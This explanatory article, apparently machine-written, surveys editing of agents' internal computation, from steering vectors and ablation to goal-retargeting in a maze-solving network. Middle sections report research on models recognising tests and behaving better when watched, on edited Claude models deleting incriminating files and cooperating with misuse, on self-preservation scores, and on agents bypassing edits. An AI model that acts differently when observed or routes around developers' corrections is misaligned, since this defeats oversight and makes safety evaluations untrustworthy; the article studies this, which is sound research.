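# Where in an agent's computation goal-directed behavior can be edited most safely

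## What can be edited in an agent, and what makes an edit safe

In machine learning, an agent is a program that takes in an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. Some agents play video games or move robot arms, and a language model with access to tools can also act as an agent. Most current agents are neural networks that learned their behavior through training, so nobody wrote down their goals in a form that a person could change. If such an agent pursues the wrong goal, its developers usually train it further. They can also edit it by finding a part of the computation that produces the behavior and changing that part directly.

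Editing can be quick and narrow, but the editor has to choose where in the agent's computation to make the change. Suppose an agent keeps walking toward a coin and its developers want it to stop. They could hide the coin from its perception, change whatever inside the network marks the coin as a target, alter the route it has planned, or forbid the steps that lead to the coin. When they work, all four edits look the same from outside, but they differ in what else they damage and in how the agent behaves when they fail.

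### From observation to action

The function that maps observations to action probabilities is the agent's policy. Take a policy that looks at a picture of a maze. The picture enters as a grid of color values, and each layer of the network computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. In an image-processing network the activations form grids called channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern across the picture. Early channels tend to respond to edges and colors. Later ones may track where the coin is, or which square to head for next. The last layer, the action head, produces a score $z_u$ for each action $u$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

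$$\pi(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

In the maze agent of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), 15 convolutional layers lie between the picture and the scores.

A language model does the same with text. It is a transformer, a network whose layers all read from and add to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to score every possible next word or word fragment. Many models also write a reasoning chain before they answer or act. This text becomes part of their input, so a model can write out a plan and then receive it as an observation. Some robot policies, called vision-language-action policies, take both camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements.

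Perception, goal, plan and action are labels people put on this sequence. A network may compute good actions without a separate goal inside it, so researchers have to test each agent to find out whether it has one.

### The kinds of edit

In the table, $h$ is a vector of activations, $a$ a single activation, $d$ a direction of length 1 in activation space, and $x'$ a second input.

| Edit | What changes | Formula |
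|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | adds or subtracts a direction | $h' = h + \alpha d$ |
| Activation patching | inserts the value from another run | $a(x) \leftarrow a(x')$ |
| Ablation | removes a component's contribution | $a \leftarrow 0$, or $a \leftarrow$ its average |
| Directional ablation | removes one direction from a vector | $h' = h - d(d^\top h)$ |
| Clamping | holds an activation at a chosen value | $a \leftarrow v$ |
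| Weight edit | changes the parameters for every future run | for example $W' = W - dd^\top W$ |
| Action mask | sets forbidden actions to probability zero | $\pi'(u \mid x) \propto m(u)\,\pi(u \mid x)$, with $m(u) = 0$ if forbidden and 1 otherwise |
| Input or text edit | changes the picture, the instruction or the written reasoning | $x \leftarrow x^*$ |

An editor usually makes a steering vector by taking the difference between the average activations on inputs that bring out a behavior and on inputs that do not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching works at scales from single neurons to whole layers.

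Some activation edits have an exact equivalent among weight edits. If a component writes $h = Wz$ into the residual stream, removing the direction $d$ gives $Wz - dd^\top Wz = (W - dd^\top W)z$, so changing $W$ once has the same effect and adds no computation at run time. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out that a steering vector has no such equivalent, because it adds the same offset whatever $z$ is. They also describe the opposite edit, $W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$, which amplifies a direction. This edit only scales what the component already writes along $d$, so it cannot create a feature that the input did not evoke.

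Setting an activation to zero sounds like switching it off. Often it isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place zero ablation, average ablation and patching on one scale. Take two matched inputs, such as a true statement and its false counterpart, on which a neuron has the values $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to $v$ then amounts to a dose of

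$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its normal value, 0 when it no longer distinguishes the two inputs, and −1 when it takes its value on the opposite input. Suppose a neuron reads 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. A dose of 0 sets it to 3. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, well past "false" and outside the range that this pair of inputs produces. The network is then computing from an activation that never occurs in normal operation, so its later behavior may reflect that unusual value as much as the loss of the feature. Ahmad and colleagues found that downstream components responded almost linearly to doses between −1 and +1, and that the response leveled off below −1.

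### Four tests of an edit

The first check is whether the behavior changed as intended and whether this particular edit caused the change. Any disturbance can alter behavior, so the check needs a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a response pattern in a language model that it labels "derailing". Removing one direction cut the pattern from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left it at 19 and 23, although this changed the wording of most responses. The chosen direction therefore accounted for most of the behavior, but not all of it.

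Preserved competence means that the agent can still do everything else it could do before the edit. If a maze agent stops seeking the coin because it now bumps into walls, the edit passes only the test of intended effect.

The third test is how an edit fails. An agent that walks efficiently to the wrong room still has its skills, so it is usually more dangerous than one that stalls in a corridor. A failed edit also doesn't always restore the original behavior. In one case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". Later training erased the edit, and the model answered "London".

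Last comes resistance to bypass, where a bypass means that the edited agent gets back to its old behavior by another route.

An edit can do better on one of these tests because it does worse on another. The simplest example is changing an edit's strength. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward irrelevant topics and found that weak steering did little while strong steering made the text incoherent. When Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brevity at full strength in every layer, early trials gave degenerate output. They then chose a separate strength for each layer to shorten answers while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

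Keeping an agent competent also makes an edit easier to bypass, because the abilities the editor wants to keep are the ones that let the agent recover. An edit that wrecks the agent is hard to bypass because it removes those abilities. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the model recovered most often at intermediate steering strengths, which pushed it off topic but left it able to write sensibly. Competence also makes some failures worse, since a more capable agent will more often reach the target it is aimed at, even when the editor has chosen a slightly wrong one.

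### Three routes of bypass

Suppose two parallel paths in a network each add 1 to the score of an action, and the agent takes the action whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Ablating either path alone halves the score from 2 to 1 but doesn't change what the agent does. Someone who measured only the score would report a large effect. Someone who tested the paths one at a time by watching the agent might conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both lowers the score to 0 and stops the behavior.

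Patching gives the opposite impression. If both paths start silent and one is given its normal value, the agent acts. Each path is sufficient for the action, but neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let path $i$ contribute $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to the score on input $x$. Patching the path from input A into input B changes the score by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B))$, which depends on both inputs. Ablating it on B changes the score by $-\beta_i\alpha_i(B)$, which depends only on B, and neither quantity limits the other. Suppose two paths each contribute 1 on A and −0.5 on B, and the agent acts when the total is above 0. On B the total is −1. Patching either path raises the total to 0.5, so the agent acts. Ablating either path raises it only to −0.5, so the agent still doesn't act.

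This is the first route, redundant components in the same forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), and it occurs in real networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that mention two people, where the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, are mainly responsible for producing the name. Ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

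In the toy network, an edit placed after the two paths join only has to change their sum, which is one argument for editing late. An action mask is the extreme case, since no path inside the network can get a forbidden action past it. But an agent acts many times, and the second route runs through later steps that correct course. A robot pushed off its path sees where it is and turns back, and a language model can do something similar in text. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, to explain how to calculate probability while they steered it toward the topic of body positions. It began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability while the steering was still on. Successful restarts like this occurred in 3.8% of its steered responses and in under 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in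 7,892 trials. The 3.8% figure counts only explicit corrections, so any unstated recoveries would add to it.

The third route is training that adapts to the edit. Glass and colleagues built a preference for short answers into the weights of five models and then trained them further on ordinary instruction data. The three Llama models stayed brief, but SOLAR-10.7B returned to about its original length. The edit had cut its average answer from 126.5 tokens (words or word fragments) to 72.1, and the training raised it to 128.2. Across all their experiments, including a second one on a different behavior, training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed or added along the steering direction. Where the behavior came back, the training had worked around the edit rather than reversing it. A developer who inspected the weights would have found the edit in place and might have wrongly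 concluded that it still worked.

Deleting more of the network does not prevent retraining from restoring a removed concept either. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed the half of a small model's neurons that responded most to place names. The model's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) for recognizing names in text fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back up to 0.915, and the concept was now represented in earlier layers.

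### Reading a feature and using it

Researchers have to find a goal in an agent's activations before they can edit it. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$ trained on labeled examples to predict a fact, such as the current target, from the activation vector $h$. Researchers must choose this fact in advance to train a probe, but not to train a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$ with most $f_i$ at zero. Many of those directions match something a person can name.

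Neither method shows that the agent uses what the method finds. If the toy network had a third unit that copied the first path's value but fed into nothing, a probe on that unit would predict the action perfectly, yet ablating the unit would not change the action. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence. A claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behavior. The survey also reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence too.

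A direction that works well for prediction can be ineffective for editing. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) trained probes on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, to predict which item the agent would gather or craft next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. In language models, *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that the direction that best separated two classes of input was the least effective to remove.

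It is also risky to infer how a model works from the fact that an edit succeeded. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares several interventions that can all change a model's answer and argues that they support different conclusions about its internal workings. A steering vector may produce the intended output without resembling anything the model computes on its own.

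### Swapping the goal and keeping the skill

The most ambitious hope for editing is that an agent's goal and its skill are separate enough to change one without changing the other. The best-known version of this idea is "Just Retarget the Search", from John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Designers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, and the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal. They would then connect the search process to that concept.

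The proposal assumes that the AI has such a concept, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals as input. Wentworth concedes that either assumption could fail. He also thinks the method is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because someone still has to choose the right target and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that even if the concept exists, it may be too fuzzy to use as a target.

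The researcher Rohin Shah disputed the second assumption in the comments on Wentworth's post, and *Highlights: Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on "Retargeting the Search"* (2023) collects part of the exchange. Shah argued that search takes a lot of computation, so training will favor shortcuts that suggest a few good plans, and those shortcuts will suit the original goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. If its goal were changed from winning to maximizing its number of pawns, its search would still run, but its rules for judging positions and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

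Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide to any destination. He added that an agent may call its search many times on subproblems, and that only the outermost call needs a new target. Shah agreed that this design was plausible but still expected real systems to rely on specialized habits. The remaining dispute is about how much of an agent's skill would still be useful after its goal changed, which will differ between agents.

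After the probes failed, researchers on the same project retrained copies of the Craftax agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or placing stone on water, and transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. But each goal needed its own set of weights, and finding them took a separate round of training. The write-up concludes that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, which an editor could strengthen, but no long-range reasoning to redirect.

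## Editing what the agent perceives

Someone who cannot find a goal inside an agent can still change what the agent perceives. A perceptual edit alters the features that a network computes from its input, but not how later steps process them. Researchers have used such edits to make a game-playing agent overlook hazards and to make language models treat a test as a real situation.

### Blinding a game agent to hazards

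Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues gave an early example in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates each level afresh, so the agent can't memorize a route. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. Besides the policy, it outputs a value, which estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, with later finishes counting for less. After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed roughly 1 level in 200.

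To find features worth editing, the researchers asked which activations moved the value. They worked in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because features elsewhere were much harder to interpret. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of that layer on image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value is $F(A(x))$. The contribution of each activation is then

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

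where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In words, the method scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual state and adds up how much each activation changes the value along the way. The contributions sum to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole difference. Coins usually contribute positively and hazards negatively.

Hilton and colleagues computed these contributions for a few thousand game images. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates data as sums of a few recurring patterns, to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a handful of directions. They labeled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. This method selects features by their effect on an output, which a linear probe does not do.

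The researchers built a directional ablation into the network by changing the next layer's weights so that the layer no longer responded to the buzzsaw direction in its input. Because that direction lay almost exactly along one channel, the edit nearly disconnected that channel. Ahmad and colleagues showed that zeroing an activation can put a network into a state it never otherwise enters. That risk is probably smaller here, because activations in this layer cannot fall below zero, and if the buzzsaw channel is at zero wherever there is no buzzsaw, zero is its normal value for a clear path.

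Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

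The two edits serve as controls for each other. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws multiplied its buzzsaw failures by 34 but did not change its failures from enemies, so the edit had not made the agent worse at avoiding obstacles in general. Blinding it to left-moving enemies was less selective, since failures from right-moving enemies rose eightfold. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have overlooked an enemy moving left and been hit after it turned around.

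The bottom row shows how much of the buzzsaws' influence remained. When the researchers made the buzzsaws truly invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit went only about 39% of the way from normal sight to complete blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50%, but going further harmed the agent's other abilities. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They had removed the connections that let information skip layers, so these other ways must also have passed through the edited layer, in different channels. One candidate is a direction they labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in a separate analysis. Removing a direction like that could also stop the agent from seeing platforms, which would explain why further blinding harmed its other abilities.

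The method also works only on agents whose features people can interpret. Two researchers judged 4% to 53% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suspect that varied training produces interpretable features, though they call the hypothesis highly unproven.

The leftover sight now looks like an early case of the redundancy that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. Later CoinRun experiments also showed an advantage of editing perception. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right will still run there, dodging enemies, after experimenters move the coin. Someone could blind that agent to buzzsaws without knowing whether it had learned to seek the coin or the far right. Researchers have since turned to temporary edits of activations, such as subtracting a "cheese vector" from a maze agent's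 activations, which resembles hiding the cheese, or adding offsets in the early layers of a key-collecting agent. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reused Hilton and colleagues' reduced network design for the key-collecting agent.

### Hiding a test from a language model

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts and classified current safety tests as tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results will overstate how safe it is. Researchers therefore suppress this recognition inside the network and check whether the model behaves worse. They use the edited model for testing, and nobody proposes to release it.

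Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes one such measurement, whose main test used 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody is logging its actions. The unedited model wrote that it was in a test more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the scenarios.

Anthropic's researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as one stating that the AI is being tested and one stating that it is having a conversation. The researchers subtracted a direction at every token and ran the scenarios again.

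Every direction made the model mention testing less often. Misbehavior stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1% and 5% for most of the others, and reached 8–9% at worst. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without any edit. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features scaled to the same size. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehavior, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the result. The control is weaker for the four paired-prompt directions because the researchers had not matched their sizes to the rest.

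The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, misbehavior rose from zero to one or a few cases, but it stayed at zero on a set about financial crimes. An earlier training snapshot of the same model was more sensitive, and in some conditions it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the final model behaved well partly because it recognized tests and partly because it had really improved.

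The side effects make the numbers harder to interpret. In one scenario, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. After the edit, it worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files without writing any reasoning about the deletion. The unedited model usually writes such reasoning when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have pushed the model into taking whatever actions the scenario offered, or may have somewhat impaired its reasoning. The researchers tuned the edit's strength by hand and discarded garbled transcripts, but a mildly impaired model would pass that filter, so some of the 8–9% may reflect impairment.

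In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with better-matched controls. The researchers built three directions from paired prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They built the control directions the same way from neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. They subtracted each direction at a tenth of the typical activation size, about the most they could subtract before the model's output degenerated. Misbehavior rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. The edit had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

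*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no hidden misbehavior of this kind in two open models either. Suppressing test awareness barely changed the self-preservation score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the score from 33.2%, to 22.4% in one direction and 27.0% in the other. Because opposite edits both lowered the score, the disturbance itself may be responsible. This model's scores also varied a lot between runs.

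An edit to what the agent perceives can come late in the network. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered test awareness most effectively in the last layers of the models they studied. Because those layers are close to the output, steering there might change what the model writes about being tested more than what it has recognized.

Measuring how evaluation awareness affects behavior has become more relevant with newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed behavior.

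### When a false picture is dangerous

In both cases the editors left the agent's goal alone. A standard model of choice helps to show what follows. Suppose an agent picks the action

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,u)$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability that it assigns to situation $s$, and $R(s,u)$ is how well action $u$ serves its goal in that situation. A perceptual edit changes $b$ and leaves $R$ as it was. Real networks may compute nothing so orderly, but the formula shows why a partial edit can fail completely. Say that a detour around a buzzsaw costs 2% of what the level is worth, and that hitting the buzzsaw costs all of it. The agent will take the detour whenever it puts the chance of a buzzsaw above 2%. An edit that lowers its estimate from 99% to 10% changes nothing that an observer could see.

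When the edit succeeds, the agent acts as it would if the false picture were true. Its behavior is then predictable, provided that the picture resembles situations it met in training and developers know how it acts in them. Developers can also stage a situation in which the picture is true and watch what the agent does. Hilton and colleagues did this by making the buzzsaws invisible, which let them measure how a fully blind agent would fare and how far their edited agent fell short of full blindness. Language-model researchers have no such benchmark because they lack a scenario that the model cannot distinguish from real use. If an edited model behaves well, the reason may be that it is well-behaved or that it still recognizes the test.

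The danger of hiding a fact from an agent depends on what harm the fact helped prevent. The blinded CoinRun agent kept its skills but ran into buzzsaws in about one level out of eight. On levels without buzzsaws, an observer would have noticed nothing wrong. Hiding a target is usually safer than hiding a hazard because the agent has nothing to head for, though it will still pursue the target if it detects the target some other way. Suppressing test awareness is acceptable in the laboratory because the files the model deletes are not real.

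Developers could make the reverse edit, so that a deployed model acts as if it were always being tested. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron toward test awareness lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, but Abdelnabi and Salem warn that a model may also comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Strengthening a model's belief that it is being tested could lead to either interpretation, and so to higher or lower compliance.

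### How a second cue undoes the edit

Agents usually have more than one source of evidence for an important fact. Suppose a model starts with even odds that it is in a test, and the answer format and the artificial wording each multiply those odds by nine. The odds are then 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. An edit that erases the format cue still leaves odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The editor has to either erase both cues or make an opposing edit strong enough to outweigh the one that remains, and strong edits damage competence.

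An experiment by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, shows this pattern. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then steered it toward deployment with a direction from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, who had trained a model to write a particular kind of code annotation only during tests and had shown that steering toward deployment made the annotations less frequent. The table gives the percentage of Donnelly and colleagues' prompts on which the sign appeared.

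| Prompts | No edit | Activations steered toward deployment | System prompt denies that it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |

Steering almost eliminated the sign where the model had rarely recognized a test anyway. It barely helped on exam questions, whose rigid answer format is a strong cue that the model is being tested. A sentence in the system prompt worked everywhere, but only if it explicitly said that the model was not being tested. Telling the model that it was in deployment left the MMLU figure at 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. The explicit denial may also have stopped the model from writing the sign, as it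 was trained to do, without changing what it recognized.

Removing every cue requires knowing what the cues are, and they differ between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) attributes evaluation awareness more to how plausible the task is than to how realistic the scenario looks. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), larger models rely less on format and more on context. An edit developed on a small model could therefore target a cue that a larger one hardly uses.

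It is also hard to check whether the belief is gone. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the section sign from the model's activations before it appeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best of their other methods reached 0.72.

An edit meant to hide a test could itself make a model suspect one, if the model can detect the edit. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven language models to report when someone had injected a steering vector. The best one detected 95.5% of injections and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. So far, though, detection has not helped models resist steering, and the trained models were easier to steer than the originals.

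## Editing the goal location inside a maze-solving agent

An editor can change where an agent heads while leaving an object in view, whereas making the agent overlook the object leaves its goals unchanged. In their 2023 paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues redirected a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes, in some cases by changing one number out of tens of thousands. As far as they knew, nobody had located a goal inside a trained policy network before. Later attempts to edit the goals of game-playing agents build on their paper.

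### A mouse with more than one goal

The network came from an earlier project on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of the maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and walked to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same reward in every training maze, so the mouse could not learn from the reward which one its trainers meant. Evan Hubinger had proposed a task of this kind in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the maze to test a remedy applied during training.

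Langosco and colleagues also trained mice on cheese placed anywhere in a larger top-right region, with one network for each region size up to 15×15 squares. The larger the region, the more likely a mouse was to go to the cheese wherever it was. Mini and colleagues picked the 5×5 network, whose behavior is mixed. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

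When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse must choose between it and the corner at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square, where the routes to the two diverge. In 5,239 mazes with such a square and with cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances helped predict whether it would: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A model using all three was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese toward the top right, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

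The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance from the decision square was short, even after the researchers controlled for how far it had to walk. This is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls, so if its only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps should affect its choice. In some mazes it settled at a spot that was neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation determines which one prevails.

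Training rewarded only reaching the cheese, so it is not obvious why a second goal survived. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up post on the same network, offers what it calls a wild guess. The mouse may first have learned to go to the corner as a rough substitute, then started to learn about the cheese, and reached a perfect score in training before the older habit had disappeared.

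Later experiments make the guess more plausible. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one color and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object. Preferences for the first object's features persisted after the second round of training, even for features that the second object lacked. These preferences were fairly orderly, since a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. However, Brown and Young changed the goal deliberately, while the cheese mouse had the same reward throughout. Editing one goal may still leave an older one controlling the agent's behavior.

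### Finding the cheese in the activations

Mini and colleagues worked on one layer, about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They built a tool that displayed these grids while they moved the cheese around a maze. In channel 55, a patch of positive values of about 0.6 followed the cheese, while the rest of the grid stayed near −0.2. They inspected all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese this way.

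A convolutional layer passes information only between neighboring positions, so a pixel's influence spreads gradually from layer to layer. By channel 55's layer, a pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 positions, and a pixel in the middle can affect 100. The layer therefore can't yet hold a route across a large maze. Channel 55 is more like a map with the cheese marked on it, which later layers use to choose a direction.

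A channel can track the cheese without influencing what the mouse does, so the researchers tested for influence with activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those recorded in a second maze, leaving the other 117 unchanged. If the 11 channels affect behavior only by conveying the cheese's location, the swap should not change what the mouse does when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved there.

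Across 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% figure would fall short of 100% even if the hypothesis were exactly right, because two cheese locations can require the same step and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. But the 11% figure means that the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location.

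A second measurement gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70% of these channels' effect remained when the location matched, and even then they changed behavior more than randomly chosen channels did. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked channels that strongly influence actions in general. They also note that an average over all squares can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at squares that decide where the mouse ends up. The decision-square test is better evidence because it avoids that problem.

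### Moving the target with one activation

If channel 55 is a map of the goal's location, editing it should change where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5, at the position matching their chosen target, and ran the rest of the network as usual. In many mazes, the mouse walked past the real cheese to the target area. The targeting is slightly imprecise because the channel's 16×16 grid covers a maze of up to 25×25 squares.

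The value +5.5 is about nine times the channel's normal activation at the cheese, so it is off-distribution. The researchers tuned it by hand on a single maze. The edit also leaves the real cheese marked in channel 55 and the other channels, so the new mark has to outweigh the existing ones. When the researchers overwrote the rest of channel 55 with −0.2, which erased the real mark there, the mouse was about as easy to redirect and slightly less drawn to the real cheese.

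To measure how well the edit worked across whole mazes, they defined a normalized path probability. Take the direct route from the starting square to a target, with squares $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t$ and the action $u_i$ that leads from each square to the next. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to those actions:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(u_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

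A three-step route with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. Taking the root keeps distant targets from scoring lower just because their routes are longer. A mouse that takes the right step 90% of the time has a 35% chance of walking 10 steps without a mistake and a 4% chance of walking 30, but the normalized score is 0.9 for both.

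The score doesn't measure the chance of reaching the target. If every step of a 20-step route had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would walk the route without a mistake in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. It could still reach the target after wandering off and turning back, but the score doesn't count those detours.

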